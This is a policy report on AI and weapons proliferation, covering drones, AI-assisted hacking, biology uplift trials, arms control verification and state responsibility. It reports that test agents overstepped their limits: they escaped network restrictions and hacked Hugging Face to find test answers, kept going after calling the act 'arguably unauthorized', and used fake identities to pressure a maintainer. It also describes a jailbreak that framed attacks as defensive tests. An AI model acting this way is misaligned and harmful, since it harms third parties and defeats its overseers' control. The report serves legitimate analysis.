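Both conventions define the weapons largely by purpose, so they can cover weapons made with new technology. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted use and the type and quantity suit that use. If a group made a poison that an AI system had invented, the ban would apply even if no list named the substance. The chemical convention has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, but the biological convention has none. UNODA describes Resolution 1540 as a complement to the chemical convention because it adds the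 duty to keep materials from non-state actors. The resolution adds the same duty for biological materials, with less support from inspectors.

### Drones

Armed groups have fought with shop-bought drones for about ten years. In October 2016 an Islamic State drone exploded in northern Iraq and killed two Kurdish fighters who were examining it. Mexico's army counted five attacks with explosive drones by criminal groups in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in roughly the first eight months of 2023. In August 2025, attackers in Colombia used a drone to bring down a police helicopter and killed at least 12 officers.

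Export controls barely cover consumer camera drones. Among drones designed to fly beyond the pilot's sight, the EU's dual-use list covers those that can fly for an hour or more and some that can fly for at least half an hour in strong wind. Many consumer models fall below those thresholds. The Arms Trade Treaty's eight categories don't cover a camera drone either, at least until someone arms it, which usually happens in a workshop after the drone has crossed its last border.

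Long-range drones have spread differently. The Houthi movement in Yemen hit Tel Aviv with a drone in July 2024, killing one person. UN investigators have repeatedly linked Houthi drones to Iranian designs and parts. In this case a state supplied much of the capability, even though a UN arms embargo had prohibited it from doing so since 2015.

AI has contributed much less so far. Consumer drones steady themselves and can follow a set route, but in most of these attacks a person flew the drone using its camera feed. Russia and Ukraine now use software that keeps a drone on its target after jamming cuts the pilot's link, and the parts it needs are cheap. A United Nations report refers to "growing concern" about non-state actors acquiring military AI, but well-documented cases of armed groups using AI to choose or follow targets are still hard to find. Groups with a state sponsor or with fighters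 who have served in Ukraine are the most likely to do so first.

### Cyberattacks by criminals and by state-linked groups

The evidence on hacking is more worrying, and it comes mostly from companies that caught their own customers doing it. Anthropic's August 2025 report on the extortion of 17 organisations also covered a seller of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller seemed unable to build the difficult parts without Claude, yet offered finished packages for $400 to $1,200.

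In February 2026 Amazon's security researchers described a Russian-speaking criminal, or small group, with limited technical skill. The attackers used commercial AI services to help them break into more than 600 network firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. They relied on weak passwords and exposed systems, and generally abandoned well-defended networks for easier ones.

Anthropic disclosed a more ambitious campaign in November 2025. It judged with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. In September they used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke the work into harmless-looking tasks and told the model that it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work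 and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions in each intrusion. Only a handful of the attacks succeeded.

Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers, who had to check its results because it sometimes reported login details that did not work or presented public information as secret. Some outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail to confirm its account. The company has an interest in showing that it catches such groups, but no obvious reason to invent a case in which its own product attacked banks and governments.

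The state-linked group already had capable engineers, who built a system to direct the model, and AI let them pursue many targets with few people. AI gave the criminals skills they lacked, but mainly enough to exploit careless victims. These cases all predate the models of mid-2026, such as Mythos 5, which are much better at finding flaws. Providers can report only what happens on their own servers, which excludes attacks that run open-weight models on private hardware, so the known cases probably understate criminal use of AI.

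No counterpart to Resolution 1540 requires states to keep hacking capability from private actors. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty, requires its parties to criminalise hacking and, with some room for exceptions, the sale of programs designed or adapted "primarily" for it. A general-purpose AI model would fall outside that provision for the same reason that it falls outside the control lists.

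### Whether AI helps novices in biology

Biology has the best evidence because researchers have run controlled trials to find out whether AI's strong performance in written tests carries over to real work. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

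*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial, which ran in a working laboratory between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet without AI. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

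| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row shows no benefit, but with four successes against five, a moderate benefit could hardly have been detected. The ratio between the groups is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, again with a wide range, from 0.74 to 2.62.

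The detailed results are consistent with a small benefit from AI. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. However, the models often gave wrong answers when a task required exact genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people with AI rated AI less useful at the end than near the start.

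Novices gained far more on tasks they could do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had answered four of the question sets without AI, and novices with AI outscored them on three. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

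That study has its own weaknesses, since participants knew which condition they were in and some had experience testing AI models. It also found that AI working alone often did better than a novice using AI, which suggests that the users were limiting the results. The benefit could therefore grow as models improve and people learn to rely on them, even without new biological knowledge.

AI may also need less human help with laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that major AI companies use, found that leading agents match or exceed experts on tasks combining biology and software. In one experiment, a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed. It adds that the tools around a model can raise its abilities and sometimes lead it to provide help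 it would refuse without them.

Trained biologists probably gain more from AI than novices do. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents let a wider range of people use specialised biological design models and let experts test far more designs. The trials of novices do not measure the effect on experts. A disaffected scientist already has the practical skill that Hong's participants lacked, although such people are rare.

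### How far open-weight models are behind

A company can monitor a closed model for misuse, so it matters how soon a downloadable model can match it. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated a gap of about one year, so the gap may not have shrunk as fast as these figures suggest.

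At the end of 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are still some months behind the best closed models. The gap varies with the task, and in June 2026 it was wider for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. Test scores can overstate the ability of a model whose developers trained it with those tests in mind.

In their biology trial, Hong and colleagues used closed models from mid-2025 with the companies' safety classifiers switched off, which is close to how someone would use an open-weight model. Even if open-weight models lag closed ones by a year, they should have reached that general level by the summer of 2026. The modest help that the trial measured is therefore probably available to anyone with suitable hardware.

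Developers of open models have begun to test for this before release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the American start-up Reflection asked novices to spend five hours planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, with no laboratory work. Some used Reflection's new Beam model and others used Kimi K3, and graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. The trial was small and its results were not statistically significant.

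The choice of comparison matters more than the sample size. Reflection wanted to know Beam's marginal risk, meaning how much it would add to what people can already download. That is a fair question about a single release, but each release raises the baseline for the next. If each new model were 10% more helpful than the last, the fifth would be 61% more helpful than the original baseline (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61), and every developer could truthfully describe its own increase as small.

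### What still holds groups back

One reading of this evidence is that most groups still lack the material, practical skill and organisation for a serious attack, and that AI supplies none of these in full. The other is that AI removes the need for skill first, leaving only material and organisation as barriers. Aum Shinrikyo can support either reading. It had trained chemists, a lot of money and its own plant, yet it produced impure sarin and failed in its attempts at biological weapons. An adviser as good as a 2026 model might have corrected some of its errors, but would not have built the plant or kept the police away.

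Cyberattacks most strongly support the view that skill is the first barrier to fall. The only material an attacker needs is a computer and an account, and AI agents can do much of the work that once needed a team. The ransomware seller and the firewall attackers apparently could not have done what they did without AI. Organisation still matters for difficult targets, as the state-linked campaign showed, but many hospitals and small companies are easier to attack.

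Drones don't support either reading very well. Years before capable AI arrived, manufacturers were already selling drones that almost anyone could fly. A Houthi drone that can reach Tel Aviv differs from a cartel's quadcopter in its engineering, its parts and the state sponsor behind it. Embargoes and export controls were meant to deny armed groups those things, but failed in the Houthi case because a government chose to break the rules.

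The evidence from biology still supports the first reading, though less strongly than the headline result of Hong's trial suggests. Novices with AI can plan like experts but mostly cannot yet carry out the plan. Forecasters seem to think other obstacles would remain even if that changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked them what it would mean if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double, a smaller increase but an alarming one for an event that could kill very large numbers of people.

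The law is strongest where these obstacles are strongest. Resolution 1540 and the two conventions require states to control physical materials and punish private weapon-makers, and a biological attacker still needs materials, so suppliers can be regulated and DNA orders screened. For hacking, where AI has most clearly replaced skill, states have agreed to punish offenders but not to keep the means of hacking from them. The judgement about biology also rests heavily on models well over a year old. Reflection has started laboratory trials with more capable models. If many more novices finished the work, that would weaken the case for relying on practical skill as a barrier.

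## Treaties and verification for autonomous weapons and advanced AI

No arms control treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons or the development of advanced AI. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. For AI development, there are so far mainly proposals from researchers.

### What makes an arms control treaty hold

New START met the usual conditions for arms control better than most treaties. Only two governments had to agree, the United States and Russia. Each accepted a limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and the treaty defined which missiles and bombers counted. Each side could watch the other's silos and submarine bases by satellite and carry out up to 18 inspections a year. If one side cheated, the other could rebuild its forces in response. Even so, inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic and never resumed.

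In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that an inspection thorough enough to expose cheating may also expose secrets that would help the other side in a war. A deal is possible only if some level of access would reveal cheating without revealing too many of those secrets. Inspectors who copy an AI model's weights obtain the model itself, whereas they can count missiles without learning how to build them.

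Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave an early statement of the problem in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which is mainly about how developers can make claims that outsiders can check. In an appendix on arms control, they note that an AI weapon's important features are in its software. Two drones may look identical even though only one chooses its own targets, and the owner can change the software after inspectors leave.

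Five years later, Brundage co-wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) with Baker, Kulp and others. It is more hopeful, partly because it deals with large AI projects rather than individual weapons. It finds that states could eventually have six largely independent ways to check projects that use thousands of advanced chips. These include security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. But engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the tools.

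| Condition | Nuclear missiles | Autonomous weapons | Large training runs | Use of a copied model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definable object | Yes | Roughly, by capability | Yes, by training compute | Hardly |
| Observable compliance | Mostly | Rarely | Largely, if states track chips | No |
| Reciprocity | Yes | Between states | Between states | No |
| Few capable parties | Nine states | Many states and some armed groups | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Anyone with a suitable server |

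Large training runs are therefore the best candidate for a treaty, although a compute limit has the weaknesses of any threshold. Private actors most clearly fail the condition of reciprocity. A state gives up a weapon because its rival does the same, but a criminal gang has no rival government whose restraint it wants in return.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and five protocols on particular dangers, such as blinding lasers. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) points out that a single great power can block a decision because the members decide by consensus. In 2023 the members asked an expert group to agree on elements of an "instrument", but did not decide whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair wrote a draft, known as the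 rolling text, and revised it over the next three years.

By September 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a binding treaty, counted 66 of them as parties to the convention.

At the group's last session, the United States and Russia had several safeguards removed from the draft, including human review of targets selected by an AI system, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation. A Chinese summary of the same investigation adds that each country brought about ten lawyers and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

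The convention's review conference met in November to decide what should follow. Peru's ambassador had proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries, including EU members Austria, Belgium and Ireland, wanted to finish within one year.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority gave way during the final night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text on the screen was still an offer to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three both had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

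Experts have two years to draft a text on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). That headline describes progress, while Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) describes failure. Both are fair, because states have agreed to write the text but have left its legal force open, and any one of them can still refuse to make it binding.

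In September, Russia's delegate had told the preparatory meeting that there was no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Science Diplomat reported that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

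The EU is not a party to the convention, and its members disagree about how fast to move. Austria told the same September meeting that another mandate only for discussion would not settle the open issues. France could accept the expert group's text but stressed that it was not a treaty. The European Parliament called for a ban in 2018.

Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. They may have enough support, since 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject in October. But the United States and Russia would probably stay out of such a treaty, at least at first.

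### What the drafts say about armed groups and transfers

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that finds, chooses and attacks a target "without intervention by a human operator". In September 2026 the chair said that whether a system qualifies depends on its capability, not its intended purpose, according to a United Nations transcript. The chair also distinguished between attacking a particular formation that soldiers have selected and letting the weapon choose targets within a class. A drone allowed to attack any tank it finds in a valley would therefore count as autonomous. An armed group's converted drone would meet the draft's description as readily as an army's purpose-built weapon.

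Under the December draft, the law of armed conflict imposes duties on "States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines". That law also applies in civil wars, so it would cover a rebel army as a party to the conflict. It often would not cover a drug cartel, because the cartel's violence may not amount to armed conflict, although its members would still be breaking ordinary criminal law.

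Two clauses in the December draft are relevant to the spread of these weapons. One directs states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, apart from small numbers for training and countermeasures. This clause would not stop a state from giving a militia a weapon it could use lawfully. The other requires states to prevent and suppress violations "by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction".

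The chair seems to have removed the transfer clause in September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the session's fourth day, records the chair removing a paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", while "should" might weaken existing duties. The removed paragraph had the same place in the numbering as the December clause. Austria regretted losing a paragraph on "manufacturing and other issues", and Armenia regretted that the revised text did not address transfer and diversion. The chair's later summary of the adopted elements covered human control, risk reduction and accountability but did not mention transfers.

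Earlier protocols to the same convention went further. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids transfers to "any State or non-State entity", and the 1996 protocol on mines allows transfers only to states and their authorised agencies. UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 also mentions the spread of autonomous weapons to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors". The experts who must now write the instrument could borrow this existing language. Such a clause would restrict sales of finished weapons, but it would not cover a workshop that adds free software to a consumer drone.

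### Verifying limits on AI development

If states agreed that nobody may train a model above a certain size without an outside check, they could look for violations by counting chips, inspecting data centres and examining records of training runs.

Chip counting would rely on a tracking system like the one Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Its main weakness is the chips that officials have already lost track of. At the rate used earlier for an H100, a run of 10^26 operations takes 70 million chip-hours, or about 32,000 chips for 90 days. The low end of SemiAnalysis's estimate is 750,000 restricted chips in China. If those were all comparable to H100s and somebody could gather them, they would be enough for 23 such runs at once.

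Inspectors can find a large data centre by its power supply and cooling. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 32,000 chips draw about 48 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies. A run of 10^24 operations over 90 days needs only about 320 chips and half a megawatt, less than many factories use. Inside the building, an inspector can count the machines but cannot tell by looking what they are computing.

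*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in their memory, while the developer keeps a record of the training data and settings. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, then repeat parts of the training to check that the declared record produces those weights.

The sample can be fairly small. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips took part in a forbidden run, and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

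P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips took part, 300 checks give a 95% chance of detection. If the developer used only chips missing from the register, no number of checks will help.

| Method | Hidden developer | Private developer | Distributed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Misses smuggled chips and those sold before the register began | Works if national law binds the company | Finds the chips but not the connection between them |
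| Data-centre inspection | Misses small sites | Needs a legal right of entry | May find only small, ordinary sites |
| Training records | Misses unregistered chips | Works, but puts trade secrets at risk | Needs records from every participant |

Private ownership is the easiest of these problems to solve, because a state can pass laws requiring companies to admit inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already inspects privately owned chemical plants on this basis.

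Small and scattered sites are harder to find. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, published a draft agreement with very low thresholds. It would ban training above 10^24 operations and require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A single cluster just under the registration threshold would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. But 300 volunteers with eight chips each could reach it together in 12 days, or in about five weeks if slow connections cut their efficiency to a third. A government would have to rely on internet providers, informers or intelligence services to find them.

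Such low thresholds would also bring many universities and ordinary businesses under international supervision, yet would still miss fine-tuning, which takes eight chips for little more than a day. Verification could therefore give governments reasonable confidence about each other's largest projects, but very little protection against people who use models that others have already trained.

### Showing restraint without full inspection

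Governments sometimes reassure each other without inspectors. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from deployment, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet steps about a week later. There was no treaty, and neither side could fully check the other's withdrawals.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for similar options for a case where rivals might attack the United States first because they fear it will gain AI powerful enough to threaten their survival. A president could publicly promise never to use AI to threaten other countries' survival, so that breaking the promise would damage the United States' reputation. Other options are to write respect for foreign sovereignty into the documents that guide a model's behaviour, or to restrict how officials may use the strongest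 systems.

A promise of this kind restrains its maker only if they would lose more than they would gain by breaking it. Patell and Guest point out that overwhelming power could make the gain enormous and an ordinary loss of reputation trivial. Leaders also change, and the same leader may want different things once domination becomes possible.

They are more optimistic when the rival is unsure. In an invented example, a government would risk a preventive war only if it saw more than a 30% chance of being crushed. It thinks there is an 80% chance that AI can give such an advantage, a 70% chance that the United States would get it, and a 60% chance that the United States would then use it. Multiplied together, these give about a 34% chance of being crushed. If American restraint lowers the last figure to 50%, the overall chance falls to 28%, below the government's threshold for war. Even an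 imperfect signal of restraint may therefore be enough to prevent one.

These measures address a government's intentions, so they give little reassurance about a company, a thief or an uncontrolled AI system. Patell and Guest note that foreign governments may see a private American firm as an extension of the state. If the firm's AI system attacked a rival's network without instructions, the rival government could take the attack as proof that the United States had broken its word.

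### Treaty-following AI

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes designing AI agents to carry out their users' instructions but refuse any action that would breach a particular treaty. For example, if two states agreed that their agents would not attack each other's electricity grids, an officer could still use an agent to plan supplies or translate intercepted messages, but it would refuse an order to shut down the other side's power stations.

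The idea is attractive because the other state would not have to monitor every order. The agents would need a way to interpret the treaty, and the article considers general rules of international law as well as special rules or tribunals for each agreement. It also argues that an agent's acts should legally count as acts of the state that deployed it.

States would still have to prove which agents they were using. A government could show inspectors a model that obeys the treaty and run a different one in a secret facility. This is the old problem that outsiders cannot see the software. An agent must also recognise a forbidden act in order to refuse it. The hackers who used Claude Code in 2025 got past its safeguards by describing an attack as a defensive test, and a military officer could try the same.

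The article covers only agents that states deploy, though it calls the question of private actors' agents "admittedly critical". The proposal does almost nothing about a criminal with an open-weight model. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed most of the safety training from a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and a user could presumably remove obedience to a treaty in a similar way. The proposal would help more with companies, since states could require by law that commercial agents follow the same treaties as government ones.

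A treaty-following agent that nobody has altered might keep refusing forbidden acts even without an operator, which a rule addressed to its owner could not achieve. But an agent that has escaped its operator's control has already departed from its design in one important way, so it would be rash to assume that the rest of the design still works. If the developer never built in the constraint, the treaty does not constrain the agent at all.

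### Treaties that do not bind everyone

Supporters of arms control reply that a treaty can be useful even if some of the most dangerous actors ignore it. It can stigmatize a weapon, reduce its supply, and oblige states to police their own territory. Their best example is the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet member states have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled anti-personnel mines, and the open trade has almost ended. The United States did not export such mines for three decades, until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

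The stigma has also influenced some armed groups. Since 2000 the Swiss organisation Geneva Call has persuaded more than 50 of them to sign a pledge not to use anti-personnel mines. Groups that hope to govern or want foreign recognition have reason to care about such a pledge. Other groups make their own mines from fertiliser and scrap metal.

Chemical weapons show a similar pattern. Islamic State made its own mustard agent and used it in Iraq and Syria in 2015 and 2016, despite a nearly universal ban. But it had to make the agent because no legitimate supplier would sell it any, and its chemical attacks killed far fewer people than its guns and bombs.

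A stigma can also fade when states feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. The war in Ukraine has given governments an equally strong reason to want autonomous drones.

Supply restrictions, like narrow list entries, would cover specialised targeting systems but not downloadable software. Stigma could influence manufacturers, engineers and investors, as well as armed groups that want recognition, but only if other people can see a violation. Anyone who finds a mine in the ground knows that it was used, but may be unable to tell from a drone's wreckage whether a pilot or a program chose the target.

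States' duty to police their territory looks the most useful against private actors, because it does not depend on those actors' consent. A clause like the one in the December draft would push states to criminalize private use of prohibited autonomous weapons and to investigate those who build them. Stigma and criminal penalties would not deter an AI agent with no operator, but the state hosting its servers would still have a duty to act once somebody had traced the agent there.

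## Responsibility and crisis management when an AI system acts without instructions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI realised only about a week after the attack that it had come from its own test.

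### The Hugging Face incident

The test measured how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) explained that it ran the test without some of the safeguards in its public products, to see the models' full ability, and that it tightly restricted the agents' network access. The agents found a way onto the open internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find the answers to the test. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

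The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, source unknown |
| 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face and informs the company |
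| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

By 16 July Hugging Face had reported the incident to "law enforcement agencies". *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) mentions local police, while The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* names the FBI. The agents had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the models its users download. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said that OpenAI had no malicious intent. It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

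Specialists disagreed about whether the agents were "rogue", as headlines called them. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) includes an objection from the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, accepted that the agents had no malicious goal of their own, but thought "rogue" was fair because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. Booth cited observers who went further and called the incident the first real-world loss of control over an AI system.

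The later evidence mostly supports Hobbhahn. In reasoning reproduced in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the intrusion continued. Agents in separate tests had also begun to exchange messages and divide up work, which OpenAI had not allowed. Woodward is right about the agents' aim, though, since they were still trying to pass the test.

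Responsibility depends less on the label than on two facts: no person chose Hugging Face as a target, and OpenAI still operated the agents and could stop the tests and lock the model away once it understood what was happening. The incident was much more serious than the Replit agent's deletion of a database in 2025, but in both cases a company's system acted beyond its instructions.

Other developers then searched their own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, the earliest in April, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The test instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing company. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed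 to reach had noticed the intrusion. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta and OpenAI had also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company in the exercise.

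The *Incident Report* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and could not say how far they had treated the exercise as fictional.

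### When an agent's act counts as a state's act

So far, American officials have treated the Hugging Face incident as a matter of domestic law. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* reports that Alabama's attorney general is investigating whether OpenAI broke consumer protection law, and Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports a similar step in California. Prosecuting anyone for hacking would be difficult because the main US computer crime statute generally requires that a person intentionally gained access.

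Both companies are headquartered in the United States, so no foreign government had an obvious claim. But if the agents had entered a hospital network in Lyon, France would have wanted to know whether the United States was responsible.

Lawyers would begin with the Articles on State Responsibility, completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments accept most of them as customary law. Under the Articles, a state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

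Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does is an act of the state. Armed forces and ministries are organs. Nuno Marques, who researches law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, points out that under Article 7 this remains true when they exceed their authority or ignore their instructions. Suppose a navy sends an agent to map a rival's port network, and the agent shuts down the cranes. The navy's state cannot escape responsibility by showing that nobody ordered the shutdown. (The agent itself is not an organ, so a court would presumably attribute the navy's conduct in deploying and running it.)

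AISI's test agents are the closest real example. The institute is part of a government department (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). On a natural reading of Articles 4 and 7, the test was therefore British state conduct, even though officials did not order or expect what the agents did. Britain would be responsible only if it had also breached an obligation. A foreign government might claim a violation of its sovereignty, but Britain has maintained since 2018 that there is no separate rule of sovereignty in cyberspace, so in its view an intrusion alone would not breach one.

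A private company is not a state organ, so a claim over OpenAI's agents would have to rely on Article 8, which covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, set a strict test for control in 1986. It found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but held that their crimes were not acts of the United States. The reason was that the United States had not had "effective control" of the operations in which the rebels committed them. In 2007 the Court applied the same test to Serbia over the Srebrenica massacre, and declined to use the looser test of "overall control" that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had preferred.

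OpenAI's agents fall far short of meeting this test. The US government had asked the company in June to release GPT-5.6 first to approved partners, but influencing a product launch does not amount to controlling a laboratory test. Government funding would not be enough either, unless officials directed the particular operation. The test is especially hard to meet when an AI agent exceeds its instructions, because the state would have to control an agent that even the company did not control.

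Governments could therefore avoid some responsibility by using contractors. A state is responsible if its navy's own agent exceeds its orders, but it may not be if the navy hires a contractor to run the same agent and gives lawful instructions. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private party does not generally assume the risk that the party will carry them out unlawfully. To hold the state responsible, the victim would have to show that officials effectively controlled the operation or that national law had given the contractor governmental powers.

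Under Article 11, a state also becomes responsible for private conduct if it afterwards acknowledges and adopts that conduct as its own. Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979 without proven orders from the government, but the Court held that official endorsement and the decision to keep the hostages turned the occupation into an act of Iran. Approval alone is not enough, so an official's praise for the skill of OpenAI's agents would not have made a state responsible for what they did. There would be a strong case for adoption if an intelligence service had taken over the agents' access to a foreign network and announced that it was keeping it.

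| Rule | Military's own agent | Company's agent | Agent with no operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| State organ (Articles 4 and 7) | Applies, even if the agent exceeds its orders | Does not normally apply | Applies only if a state organ set it loose |
| Instructions or control (Article 8) | Not needed | Applies if the state controlled the particular operation | Does not apply |
| Later adoption (Article 11) | Not needed | Applies if the state adopts the act | Possible, but unlikely |
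| Due diligence | Adds little | Applies to the state where the company operates | Applies to the state hosting the servers |

### Due diligence

Due diligence, the last row of the table, does not depend on attributing the agent's act to anyone. It is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop serious harm to other states from its territory. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

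The precedent suits AI agents because the victim does not have to prove who acted or why. Schmid and Erceiş (2023), in *The Attribution of Omissions*, argue that when a state fails to do what due diligence requires in cyberspace, the failure is the state's own omission. Attributing it is therefore much simpler than governments seem to realise.

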